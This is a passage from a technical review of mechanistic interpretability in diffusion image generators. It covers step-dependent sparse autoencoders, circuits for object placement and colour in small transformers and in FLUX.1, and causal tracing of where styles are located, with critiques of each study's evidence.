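| Average rise in CLIP similarity | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Edits at early denoising steps could move objects. Style edits at those steps changed the composition drastically without producing the intended style, and style edits at the final steps altered only small textures. A success rate of 69% or 78% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change unrelated to style would probably raise the CLIP score about half the time.

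The placement test used a tenth of the strength in the middle stage that it used in the early one, so the table doesn't separate the effects of time and strength. More strength might not have helped, since the weaker middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures. In one middle-stage example, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book while the large existing book stayed where it was. The book features could still change what was drawn at a position, but they no longer rearranged the scene.

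The style result depends more heavily on the dictionaries. Tinaz and colleagues chose the three features by looking at images that activated them at the middle step, and then looked for counterparts at the other steps by comparing Word2Vec vectors. The labels name objects, so two features with similar labels may not represent the same style. Early style edits may have failed partly because the matched features were the wrong ones. (The cartoon feature has the number 1,722 in all three dictionaries, perhaps because training began from the same random weights, but the other two features have different numbers at each step.)

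Mazur and colleagues avoided both problems in FLUX.1-schnell by suppressing the same features with the same strength at different steps. Suppressing features for "cat" at the prompt's token positions during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 images, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none. In one example, early suppression removed the watercolour style, and late suppression left the image looking the same.

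That example seems to contradict the claim that style emerges in the middle of the run, but Mazur and colleagues removed information that came from the prompt, while Tinaz and colleagues added a style directly to the image positions. A model may need the word "watercolor" early and still be able to take on an added style later. The example also covers only one prompt, and half of a four-step run is hard to compare with a stage of a 50-step run.

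### Adjusting for the step

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained a step-conditioned SAE on each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α. Before encoding an activation $x$ from step $t$, the program rescales and shifts it:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t).$$

A small network computes the two adjustments for each channel. Its initial weights come from the part of PixArt that adjusts activations to the noise level. Suppose a channel is usually 4 on a shadow early in the run and 2 later. If scale$(t)$ is 0 early and 1 later, the encoder receives 4 both times, so one feature can detect the shadow at both steps.

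Conditioning lowered the squared reconstruction error on new images from 0.0123 to 0.0102. It also raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944, but training a plain SAE on a random sixteenth of the image positions raised it further, to 0.962. Conditioning mattered more for Mazur and colleagues' transcoders for the text positions of FLUX.1-schnell, which had twice the error or needed several times as many active features without it.

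Good reconstruction is also easier for TIDE than in most studies. Its standard dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%. If this means that 5% of the features can be active, each position may use about 3,700, compared with 10 to 160 in Surkov and colleagues' SAEs.

Huang and colleagues also replaced activations with their reconstructions during generation. In PixArt-α, this raised FID from 7.30 to 7.45 with TIDE and to 7.93 with a plain SAE. The score for giving objects the right colours fell from 0.688 to 0.647 with TIDE and to 0.602 without conditioning. In FLUX.1-dev, FID hardly changed with TIDE (10.09 to 10.13), but the colour score fell from 0.612 to 0.549. The reconstructions therefore lose some information about which colours belong to which objects, which FID does not measure.

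Huang and colleagues edited images by changing features in the second-to-last block. Erasing or reversing the most active features removed Rococo ornament from a building, and scaling up features taken from a target image gradually made a boy look older. Replacing all the features at one step changed the whole image. The evidence is mostly examples, and Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the earlier version of the paper that the edits don't match those of specialized methods. TIDE reduced the rate of unsafe images from 17.8% to 0.64% in a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that tend to produce them, but FID worsened from 16.40 to 19.72.

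The earlier version also reports that TIDE's features change abruptly at the step where contours form. However, TIDE's training loss penalizes differences between neighbouring steps, so the training partly determines how much the features change from step to step. Training without that penalty would show whether the jump still occurs at the same step.

### Training on what changes

An SAE trained on whole trajectories spends much of its capacity on content that one step passes to the next. Yeung and colleagues remove this content first. They normalize the activations at each recorded step $i$, giving $\bar a_i$, and fit a linear prediction from the previous recorded step. The transition residual is the part that the prediction misses:

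$$r_i=\bar a_i-(W_i\,\bar a_{i-1}+b_i).$$

$W_i$ and $b_i$ are fitted separately for each image position. The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, $[\bar a_0,r_1,\dots,r_5]$, with each part normalized again. The method is called ReSAE.

If the prediction for a single channel is always 0.8 times the previous value, and content with a value of 1 enters at the third recorded step, the activations are 0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. A feature trained on these raw values has to cover four steps. The residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a ReSAE feature needs to cover only the step where the content enters. Running the prediction forward from that step recovers the feature's full course.

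The same point follows from the training error. Let $e_i$ be the error in the reconstructed activation at step $i$. Subtracting the reconstructed residual from the true one cancels $b_i$ and leaves

$$r_i-\hat r_i=e_i-W_i\,e_{i-1}.$$

If an error follows the linear prediction at later steps, the right-hand side is zero, so ReSAE's loss counts the error only once, whereas the loss of an SAE trained on raw trajectories counts it again at every later step. ReSAE's training therefore favors features tied to single transitions.

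Yeung and colleagues compared four designs with roughly equal numbers of active features. To test whether the features record when something changed, they took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four steps. They then used a linear classifier to predict the step from the difference between the SAE activations with and without the switch.

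| | ReSAE | Raw trajectories | Separate SAEs on residuals | One pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature spans all steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variance of residuals explained | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance of raw activations explained | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Switch identified, all features (chance is 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Switch identified, five features | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

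ReSAE describes changes in activations better but the activations themselves worse, as the error formula predicts. Separate SAEs identify the switch best when the classifier can use all features, which is unsurprising because each of their features belongs to a single step.

Early switches change the picture more, so the size of the difference partly indicates when the switch happened. After Yeung and colleagues removed this clue by scaling every difference to the same length, ReSAE's accuracy rose to 0.54 and that of raw trajectories fell to 0.27. They also tried to identify the step without a classifier, using the time courses of the five features that changed most. This worked in 60% of cases for ReSAE and 25% for raw trajectories, which almost always gave the first transition as the answer. When the second prompt was used from the start, ReSAE correctly identified the first transition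 for 260 of the 290 pairs.

The features carry timing information, but five features were no better than chance at identifying the kind of edit. No design was clearly better for steering. At an LPIPS distance of 0.15 from the original, CLIP similarity to the new prompt rose by 0.18 with ReSAE and by 0.14 with either a reused one-step dictionary or no dictionary, but the 95% intervals overlapped heavily.

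Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with a step-conditioned SAE like TIDE on a class-conditional diffusion transformer. With five features, ReSAE identified a switch of class in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style SAE in 54%, compared with 33% by chance. The two performed equally well once the size of the difference was removed.

### Active features that no longer matter

Features found at one step often reappear at others. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained a single step-conditioned dictionary on four SDXL blocks and all 50 steps. For each concept, they picked the ten features most specific to it during one part of the run, then did the same for a shifted part. The two sets shared about eight or nine of their ten features, an average overlap of 0.735 (shared features divided by all features in either set). The overlap is lower over the whole run. In block down.2.1, the share of a concept's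 top five features that matched those at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

A cat feature can be active throughout the run even though suppressing it works only at the beginning. Late in the run the latent already contains a cat, and the feature may only be responding to it.

Late changes also affect the image less. Changing the predicted noise by $\delta$ moves the estimate of the clean image by $-(b_t/a_t)\,\delta$, where $a_t$ is the weight of the image and $b_t$ is the weight of the noise. When the weights are equal, the estimate moves by as much as the predicted noise changed. When the noise has a tenth of the image's weight, the estimate moves by only a tenth as much, which may be enough to alter a texture but not to move a dog across the picture.

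The prompt-switch experiment supports this explanation without relying on a dictionary. In the edited region, the LPIPS distance between the original and switched images had a 90th percentile of 0.63 for the earliest switch and 0.04 for the latest. Even a completely new prompt has almost no visible effect late in the run, so the failure of late feature edits isn't evidence that the features are wrong. The conclusion that layout becomes fixed early is fairly safe and agrees with Prompt-to-Prompt.

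Claims about when features act are much less secure, because the results depend on how the SAE was trained and how the effect is measured. By Yeung and colleagues' measure, 64% of ReSAE features have at least three fifths of their effect at one transition, compared with 4% of features trained on raw trajectories. When they measured plain differences between steps instead of departures from the linear prediction, the shares were 59% for ReSAE and 37% for the raw-trajectory SAE. Although both SAEs learned from the same images, 21% of ReSAE features peak at one of the last two transitions, compared with 3% of raw-trajectory features.

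Lei and Yao report that concepts move from the block down.2.1 toward later blocks as denoising proceeds, with some features fading in down.2.1 while others grow in up.0.1. A dictionary shared across blocks makes this comparison possible, but training it also pushes the blocks' average feature activations closer together. Repeating the measurement with separately trained dictionaries would show whether the movement depends on the shared training.

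It is also still unclear whether style has its own stage in denoising. A fairer test than the existing ones would use one feature whose activation at each denoising step is known, and adjust its strength at each step so that the estimate of the clean image always changes by the same amount. If the feature still changed style most effectively in the middle steps, neither the way features are matched across steps nor the shrinking effect of interventions on the image estimate could explain the result.

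## Circuits for object placement, colour and competing concepts

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of a network's computation whose nodes are components such as attention heads. An edge between two nodes means that the output of one contributes to the input of the other. An experimenter who alters one component can therefore use the circuit to predict which others will change. A list of the features active on "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" might include red, cubes and "left", but without the connections it would not show how "left" affects the cube's position.

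Such predictions can be inconclusive in a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, points out that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so it is often hard to show that a circuit is strictly necessary or sufficient. The most complete circuit found so far in an image generator comes from a model small enough to have little redundancy.

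### Two heads in a small transformer

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan trained models on 10,000 synthetic pictures. Each picture has a red shape and a blue shape on a grey background, with a caption such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The models follow the PixArt design, so the prompt reaches the image only through cross-attention. The largest has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and divides the picture into 64 patches.

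In one version, every token gets a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the sentence. These vectors contain nothing about the other words, so the image network has to combine the words itself. The network placed the objects correctly in 84% of images, about as often as a version with T5 (81%). Without the position codes, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" give the network the same set of vectors, and accuracy fell to 21%. Among the images that had the right shapes in the right colours, half had the right arrangement, as guessing would produce.

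Wang, Fan and Pan searched for the responsible heads with a method they call attention synopsis. A program outlines the shapes in each finished picture, which assigns the patches to objects, and sorts the words of the prompt into groups such as relation words and shape words. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, it then adds up the attention from one group of patches to one group of words and averages over the $T$ denoising steps:

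$$S_{\ell,h}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_{i,j}A_{\ell,t,h}(i,j)\,m_i\,n_j.$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of patch $i$ that the object covers, and $n_j$ is 1 for words in the chosen group and 0 for others. This reduces more than 10 million attention maps to a few small tables with one number per head.

In the table for relation words and the object named first, one head stands out: head 8 of layer 2, or L2H8. It is active from the first denoising step, when the latent is still pure noise, so its queries cannot depend on anything the model has drawn. They can depend on where each patch is, because every patch carries a position code. Let $p_i$ be the code of patch $i$ and $e$ the vector of a relation word. The head's score for that word is

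$$\text{score}_i=\frac{(p_iW_Q)\,(eW_K)^\top}{\sqrt d}.$$

Wang, Fan and Pan computed these scores from the weights and found a smooth gradient across the picture for each relation. For "above", the scores are highest at the top. The map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". As an example with invented numbers, suppose $x$ runs from −1 to 1 across the picture and $y$ from −1 to 1 down it, and the scores are $3x$ for "right" and $3y$ for "below". Their sum is 6 in the lower right corner, 0 at the centre and −6 in the upper left corner. The patches in the lower right therefore take in the most from the relation words, and L2H8's output there tags where the first object should go.

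L4H3 supplies each object's shape by connecting the object's patches to its shape word, wherever that word appears in the sentence. It is most active at steps 4 to 8 of 14.

When L2H8 could not read the relation words, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Random placement would score about 30%, so the model seems to have lost almost all of its ability to place objects. The chance level is this high because the test counts "above" as correct if the first object is more than eight pixels higher, even if it is also far to one side. Two objects at random positions would pass about 42% of the time for the four plain directions and 18% for the four diagonals.

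Blocking L4H3 from reading the shape words lowered shape accuracy only from 90% to 76%. Picking two different shapes at random would be correct a third of the time, so the model must have other ways of getting the shape from the prompt.

Wang, Fan and Pan also tested the connection between the two heads, which few studies of image generators do. They added L2H8's output, the tag, to the patches' position codes and fed the result to L4H3. The tagged patches then attended to the word "square". With the position codes alone, attention showed no clear pattern. L4H3 can therefore respond to the tag, although in a normal run its input also contains everything else that earlier layers have written. Removing only the tag from that input during generation would test whether L4H3 relies on it.

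Relation heads also appeared in two smaller models with six layers each. The smallest model, with three layers, had none and could not do the task.

### When the encoder has already mixed the words

In the version with T5, attention synopsis found no clear relation head. Hiding the relation words from the image network had little effect, because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors of other words. Hiding the second shape word cut accuracy on shapes, colour binding and relations by 50%. This drop alone doesn't prove that the relation is in that word's vector, because an image with a missing shape also fails the test for relations.

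Better evidence comes from changing the vector. Wang, Fan and Pan modelled the second shape word's vector as a sum of parts for its own shape, its colour, the other shape and the relation:

$$v\approx v_{\text{shape 2}}+v_{\text{colour 2}}+v_{\text{shape 1}}+v_{\text{relation}}.$$

They then subtracted the part for "lower left" from a prompt's vector and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours. In this model, L3H7 turns the relation part into a gradient across the picture, much as L2H8 does with the relation word itself.

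The T5 version is also fragile. Adding "the" before a shape, which the training captions never do, disrupts the placement. The table gives the 12-layer models' accuracy on relations, in percent.

| Text encoder | "square is above circle" | "square is above the circle" | "square above the circle" | "the square is above the circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 83.3 |
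| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 40.0 | 52.9 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 79.4 |

With "the" added before the second shape word, the T5 model still draws the right shapes in the right colours, but it places the first object 34 pixels further left on average, about a quarter of the picture's width. The added word changes T5's vector for the second shape word, partly along the directions that the model decodes as relations.

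Wang, Fan and Pan conclude that taking everything from one mixed vector makes a model brittle. The CLIP results count against this as a general rule. A six-layer CLIP model also depends mainly on the second shape word, and hiding the relation word barely affects it, yet it handles "the" as well as the model with random vectors does. T5's vectors may change more when "the" appears, or change in a more disruptive direction. A model trained on varied captions could also have learned to ignore the word.

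The paper also suggests that text encoders may be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real generators. A later experiment on deployed models makes this less likely. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position. This removes the information the encoder added from the rest of the prompt but keeps the word's identity and position. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2 Klein followed prompts about as well as before, including prompts about spatial relations, according to a vision-language model that compared the images. They still distinguished "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. These models can therefore work out relations from separate words, as the small model with random vectors does, although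 they may also use the context the encoder adds when it is available.

There is little evidence that a pretrained model has the same heads. PixArt-Sigma handled only 8 of 30 pairs of objects reasonably well. On its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, but the nouns also mattered. Three heads had suitable gradients in their weights, but Wang, Fan and Pan do not report ablating them.

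### Tracing features through FLUX.1

FLUX.1 has far too many heads and prompts for a comparable analysis, and its MLP layers also transform the heads' outputs. Mazur and colleagues therefore trace connections between sparse features. An SAE is awkward for this because it only describes activations at one point in the network. If one SAE feature comes before an MLP layer and another after it, the link between them passes through all the layer's nonlinear neurons.

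A transcoder replaces the MLP layer with something easier to trace. It receives the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_{\text{mod}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x_{\text{mod}}$ is the input after an adjustment for the denoising step. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, with an encoder row and a decoder column as in an SAE.

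Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders for FLUX.1-schnell, each with 49,152 features. Each of the first 16 double-stream blocks has one for its text stream and one for its image stream. They also trained SAEs of the same design at three blocks, where the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output as well as the SAEs or slightly better. When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLP layers at once, the pictures kept their composition and most of their style but differed in fine detail.

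To trace a particular feature, the researchers build a "local replacement model", which is valid for one prompt and one denoising step. They run FLUX.1 once and store the attention weights, the factors by which the network normalizes each vector, and the error of each transcoder. They then hold these fixed and add the stored errors to the transcoders' outputs, so the replacement model gives the same result as the original. With the set of active features also fixed, every computation between two features is linear.

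The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then a simple product, which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

The decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is what the earlier feature writes, $J$ describes how the frozen network carries it forward, and the encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ measures how much of it the later feature picks up. Because $J$ contains the attention weights, a text feature can contribute to an image feature. Adding up all the sources gives the later feature's value before its ReLU, $h_t$, apart from a constant $b_t$:

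$$h_t-b_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Take an image feature for red on the prompt "a white stop sign". The numbers here are invented.

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature for "stop sign" | 4 × 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Text feature for "white" | 3 × (−0.4) | −1.2 |
| Earlier image feature for red | 2 × 0.6 | +1.2 |
| Transcoder errors | | +0.3 |
| Input vectors | | +0.2 |
| Constant | | −0.5 |
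| Value before the ReLU | | 2.0 |

The red feature is active even though the prompt asks for white. Removing the contribution of "stop sign" would reduce the feature's activation to zero. The earlier red feature may also depend on "stop sign", so the program repeats the calculation for the most important sources, up to 1,000 times for each graph. This takes about 40 minutes. After pruning, a typical graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and more than 16,000 edges. The circuits in the paper are small parts of these graphs that the researchers selected and grouped by hand.

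The sum is exact before pruning, but it includes error terms, which leave part of the total unexplained. For image features, other features supply 46% of the total in the pruned graphs on average, and error terms supply 30%. For text features, other features supply 84%. The graphs also stop at block 16, before the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks.

The replacement model is linear by construction, so its predictions could be wrong for FLUX.1 itself. Mazur and colleagues checked this by subtracting one feature's natural contribution in the original network and measuring the change in other features. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 in graphs for image features and 0.56 in graphs for text features. It was 0.64 in FLUX.1-dev and 0.57 in Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, where they tested only image features. The graphs therefore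 identify important connections fairly well, but the tested features come from the paper's own case studies.

The researchers found those cases by examining about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention then worked. In most of the larger tests, annotators did not know what had been changed in each image. These precautions make the individual results more reliable, but because the graphs were selected, they do not show that such clear circuits are typical.

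### Less text with every step

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at all four denoising steps of FLUX.1-schnell and added up the sizes of each stream's contributions. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. They repeated this in two other models at matching noise levels. The table gives the text stream's share in percent.

| Share of noise in the latent | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium |
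|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.5 |
| About 75% | 28.6 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| About 50% | 11.1 | 10.8 | 56.2 |
| About 25% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 36.1 |

The high share at the start is unsurprising because the image stream then contains only noise. The fall is consistent with the finding that suppressing a cat's text features removes the cat only if done during the early steps. Each graph covers a single step and counts the prompt's earlier contributions as image input, so the late share of 5.4% does not measure the prompt's total effect on the image at that point.

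In Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, the shift is only about half complete. Much of the text's share comes directly from the encoder's vectors rather than from text features. This direct path still supplies 17% at the last level, compared with about 1% in the two FLUX models.

### Dogs, cats and baseball bats

Contributions can be negative, so a graph can show that one concept suppresses another. In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They guessed that it suppresses cats when the prompt is for a dog. To test this, they multiplied feature activations by negative numbers in 12 scenes with three seeds each.

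| Prompt | Intervention | Result in 36 images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | The cat disappears in 32 |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | No cat appears |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | The dog disappears in 29, and a cat appears in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | A cat appears in 13 |

The combination, identified from the graph, produced a cat far more often than either change alone. Ranking features by their activity on cats would not have revealed a feature that is active on "dog".

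However, the experiment doesn't show that the suppressor normally prevents a cat from appearing. Reversing it 30-fold pushes the image toward a cat, whether or not there was anything to suppress. Setting the suppressor to zero while removing the dog would test this directly. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths also differ between the rows, so the table lacks a result for the dog features alone at −20.

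Graphs also contain features that support a concept without being active on its name. For "a baseball bat on a table", five text features active on the bat's name supply the concept, and five others, active on words such as "batter" and "glove", supply its context. Multiplying the context features by −15 left a bat-shaped object that people no longer recognized as a bat in 87.5% of images. Doing the same to the concept features had this result in 27.1%. The size of this difference depends on the judge, since a vision-language model still classified many of these objects as bats and put the figure for the context features at 37.5%.

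The prompt "a bat" can refer to the animal or the baseball bat. FLUX.1-schnell generated the animal with all five seeds tried, although the graph also contained baseball features with positive contributions. Amplifying the context features to 30 times their natural activation produced the baseball meaning in 33% of images, and amplifying them to 100 times produced it in 70%.

Finding the relevant text features does not always provide control over the image. For "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that respond to "without". Amplifying them 30 times raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 images. For "five apples", the features for two through eight are active together. Prompts for five objects produced an average of 5.3, and amplifying the feature for "five"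 raised this to 6.4. Larger numbers give more objects, so the features encode the order of the numbers but not their exact values.

### Red stop signs

FLUX.1 often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the real graph, as in the invented example, the text features for red that are active on "stop sign" outweigh those for white. Suppressing only the image feature for red corrected fewer than half of the images. When Mazur and colleagues also suppressed three of the text features that feed it, the requested colour appeared in 26 to 30 of 30 images for each of three prompts.

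Four features might work better than one simply because there are more of them. To test this, the researchers compared several ways of choosing the other three, using eight prompts and 30 seeds. Every intervention multiplied the activations by −80. The table gives percentages of images, as judged by one annotator.

| How the three companions were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
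|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| No companions, only the image feature for red | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's features produced the requested colour more often than those chosen by co-activation (82.1% against 76.7%), but the difference is not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects, by a significant 7.9 percentage points, but that gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model judged the same images. The graph's features destroyed the blue strawberry with all 30 seeds, but only about three objects in the other 210 images. The comparison somewhat favours the graph, because its three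 features had already worked on three of the eight prompts.

The replications are stronger evidence for the graph because Mazur and colleagues selected the features separately in each model before generating any images. The same vision-language model judged the results, counting only images that were red without an intervention.

| | FLUX.1-dev, graph | FLUX.1-dev, co-activation | Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, graph | Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, co-activation |
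|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested colour | 81.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 41.4 |
| Object destroyed | 7.2 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 57.6 |

The graph does better on both measures in both models, but it still destroys a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, so it is not very precise. As with the suppressor, such strong reversals don't show how much an ordinary red stop sign depends on these features.

Colour leakage is harder to explain this way. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of the image feature for blue contains a few text features for red, with contributions 10 to 100 times smaller than the main ones. Amplifying such features 30-fold turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. Any strong red feature might do that, so a fairer test would start from images in which the colour leaked without intervention, set these features to zero and see whether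 the blue returns.

### Left and right in FLUX.1

For a prompt with a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, the graph of an image feature for red contains text features for "left". If the two objects swap places in the prompt, the graph contains text features for "right" instead. These text features are active on whole phrases such as "red house on the left", so by layer 7 the text stream has combined the object with its location, as T5 does for the small transformer.

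Multiplying the "left" features by −10 and the "right" features by 10 put the red object in the right half of 85% of 80 images. The opposite change did not alter the composition in 97.5% of images, as expected, because the object was already on the left. The usable range of factors is narrow, since a factor of 3 changed almost nothing and a factor of 30 ruined 59 of the 80 images.

It is still unknown how FLUX.1 turns the word "left" into an object on the left side of the canvas. In the small transformer, head L2H8 does this by comparing position codes with relation words as it computes its attention weights. DifFRACT treats attention weights as fixed numbers, so its graphs can show that information passed from a phrase to a patch but not why the patch attended to that phrase. This may be why Mazur and colleagues found no clear location features in the image stream.

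Blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens is one way to study part of what the graphs hold fixed. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, using FLUX.2, which can take a reference image along with the prompt. When they stopped the text tokens from attending to the reference, its colour and style usually disappeared from the result. Stopping the new image's tokens from attending to the reference affected colour and style much less, but a person's identity was lost. Colour and style therefore travel mainly through the text tokens, while a person's identity passes directly from the reference to the new image.

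The same method could locate the missing step for placement. One would block attention from FLUX.1's image patches to "on the left", one layer at a time, and record where the house appears. If the house's position depended on a few layers, one could then check whether any head in those layers has a gradient like that of L2H8.

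## Where concepts and styles are located

Researchers have also tested which layers of an image generator are responsible for objects, famous people and artists' styles, and they often report that only a few are. But "the style is in this layer" can mean three things:

- **Storage:** the layer's weights hold what the style looks like.
- **Entry:** information about the style passes from the prompt to the image in this layer.
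- **Editing:** a change to this layer adds or removes the style.

Most experiments test entry or editing, although the papers often describe their results as storage.

### Three layers and one painter

Suppose three layers of an image network matter for Van Gogh. Layer A reads the prompt and copies a short code for "Van Gogh" to the image positions. Layer B, an MLP, turns this code into a pattern of swirling brushstrokes. Layer C paints whatever pattern it receives. Only B holds what the style looks like, but the usual tests would give these results:

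| Test | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the name from the prompt that this layer reads | Style disappears | No effect | No effect |
| Copy this layer's output from a normal run into a run without the name | Style returns | Style returns | Style returns |
| Edit this layer's weights | Can remove the style | Can remove the style | Can remove the style |

The first test points to A, and the other two don't distinguish between the layers. Side effects could rule out C, since an edit there would also remove swirls from pictures unrelated to Van Gogh. But they wouldn't separate A from B, because an edit that makes A copy a neutral code only for Van Gogh's name would have as few side effects as an edit to B.

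### Restoring one layer at a time

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing, a method from research on language models, to Stable Diffusion. It compares three runs:

1. The clean run uses the normal prompt.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the word embedding of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so the picture no longer follows the prompt.
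3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but replaces one layer's output with that of the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, the layer counts as causal. The size of the effect is the difference in CLIP score between the restored and corrupted images, both compared with the original caption $c$:

$$\text{effect}=\left|\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}},c)-\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},c)\right|.$$

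The researchers set a cutoff for the CLIP score by having people judge the images for ten prompts per attribute. They then applied it to 560 captions about style, 560 about colour, 168 about objects and 56 about actions. They also tried viewpoints and numbers of objects, but Stable Diffusion often got these wrong even without noise.

Causal layers were spread across the U-Net, with more in the upsampling half than elsewhere, and they differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, while the cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. The other cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect, and most causal layers were convolutional or self-attention layers.

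Basu and colleagues conclude that the first self-attention layer stores knowledge about style. This is doubtful because the layer comes before any cross-attention, so nothing from the prompt can have reached it at the first denoising step. At later steps of the clean run, it receives a latent that already has some of Van Gogh's style, and restoration copies this information into the corrupted run. The layer may only be passing on what other layers added earlier. This would also explain why there are many causal layers in the enlarging half, whose outputs are closer to the finished picture. Restoring some layers even recovered the picture after the researchers had added noise to the whole prompt, not just the subject.

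The text encoder gave a much simpler result. CLIP's encoder has 12 blocks, but for all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject restored the picture.

The researchers then edited the output matrix of that layer, $W'$. For each caption, let $k_i$ be the vector that the matrix receives at the last token of the subject, and $v_i$ the output it gives for a neutral replacement such as "painting". The new matrix $W$ minimizes

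$$\sum_i\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term keeps the new weights close to the old ones. With a single caption, a $k$ of length one and $\lambda=1$, the new output for $k$ lies halfway between the old output and $v$, while inputs at right angles to $k$ keep their old output. The formula has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second. When the researchers changed who the model draws as the US president, the CLIP similarity to the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

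The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had almost no effect. Tracing and editing therefore point to the same layer, but neither shows that this layer stores what Van Gogh's paintings look like. The layer comes first, so its output determines what all the later ones receive. If the program repairs the vector for "Gogh" only in the sixth layer, information from the noisy version has already passed into the end marker's vector several times. That alone would make a repair in the first layer more effective, wherever the model stores its knowledge of the painter.

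### Withholding the name from a few layers

Only some models have the single site in the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which has two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, a U-Net model with a T5 encoder. In SDXL's U-Net, only about 5% of the layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal layers.

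LocoGen is a test for locating styles and facts in cross-attention layers. To locate a style, it gives most of these layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives $m$ adjacent layers a prompt without the artist's name. It tries every window of $m$ adjacent layers and keeps the one that most reduces the image's CLIP similarity to the full prompt. If no window reduces the similarity below a threshold, it tries a larger $m$. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it gives the selected layers the correct answer and keeps the window that most increases the image's similarity to that answer.

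The table gives the position at which the best window starts.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney (Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Varies | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

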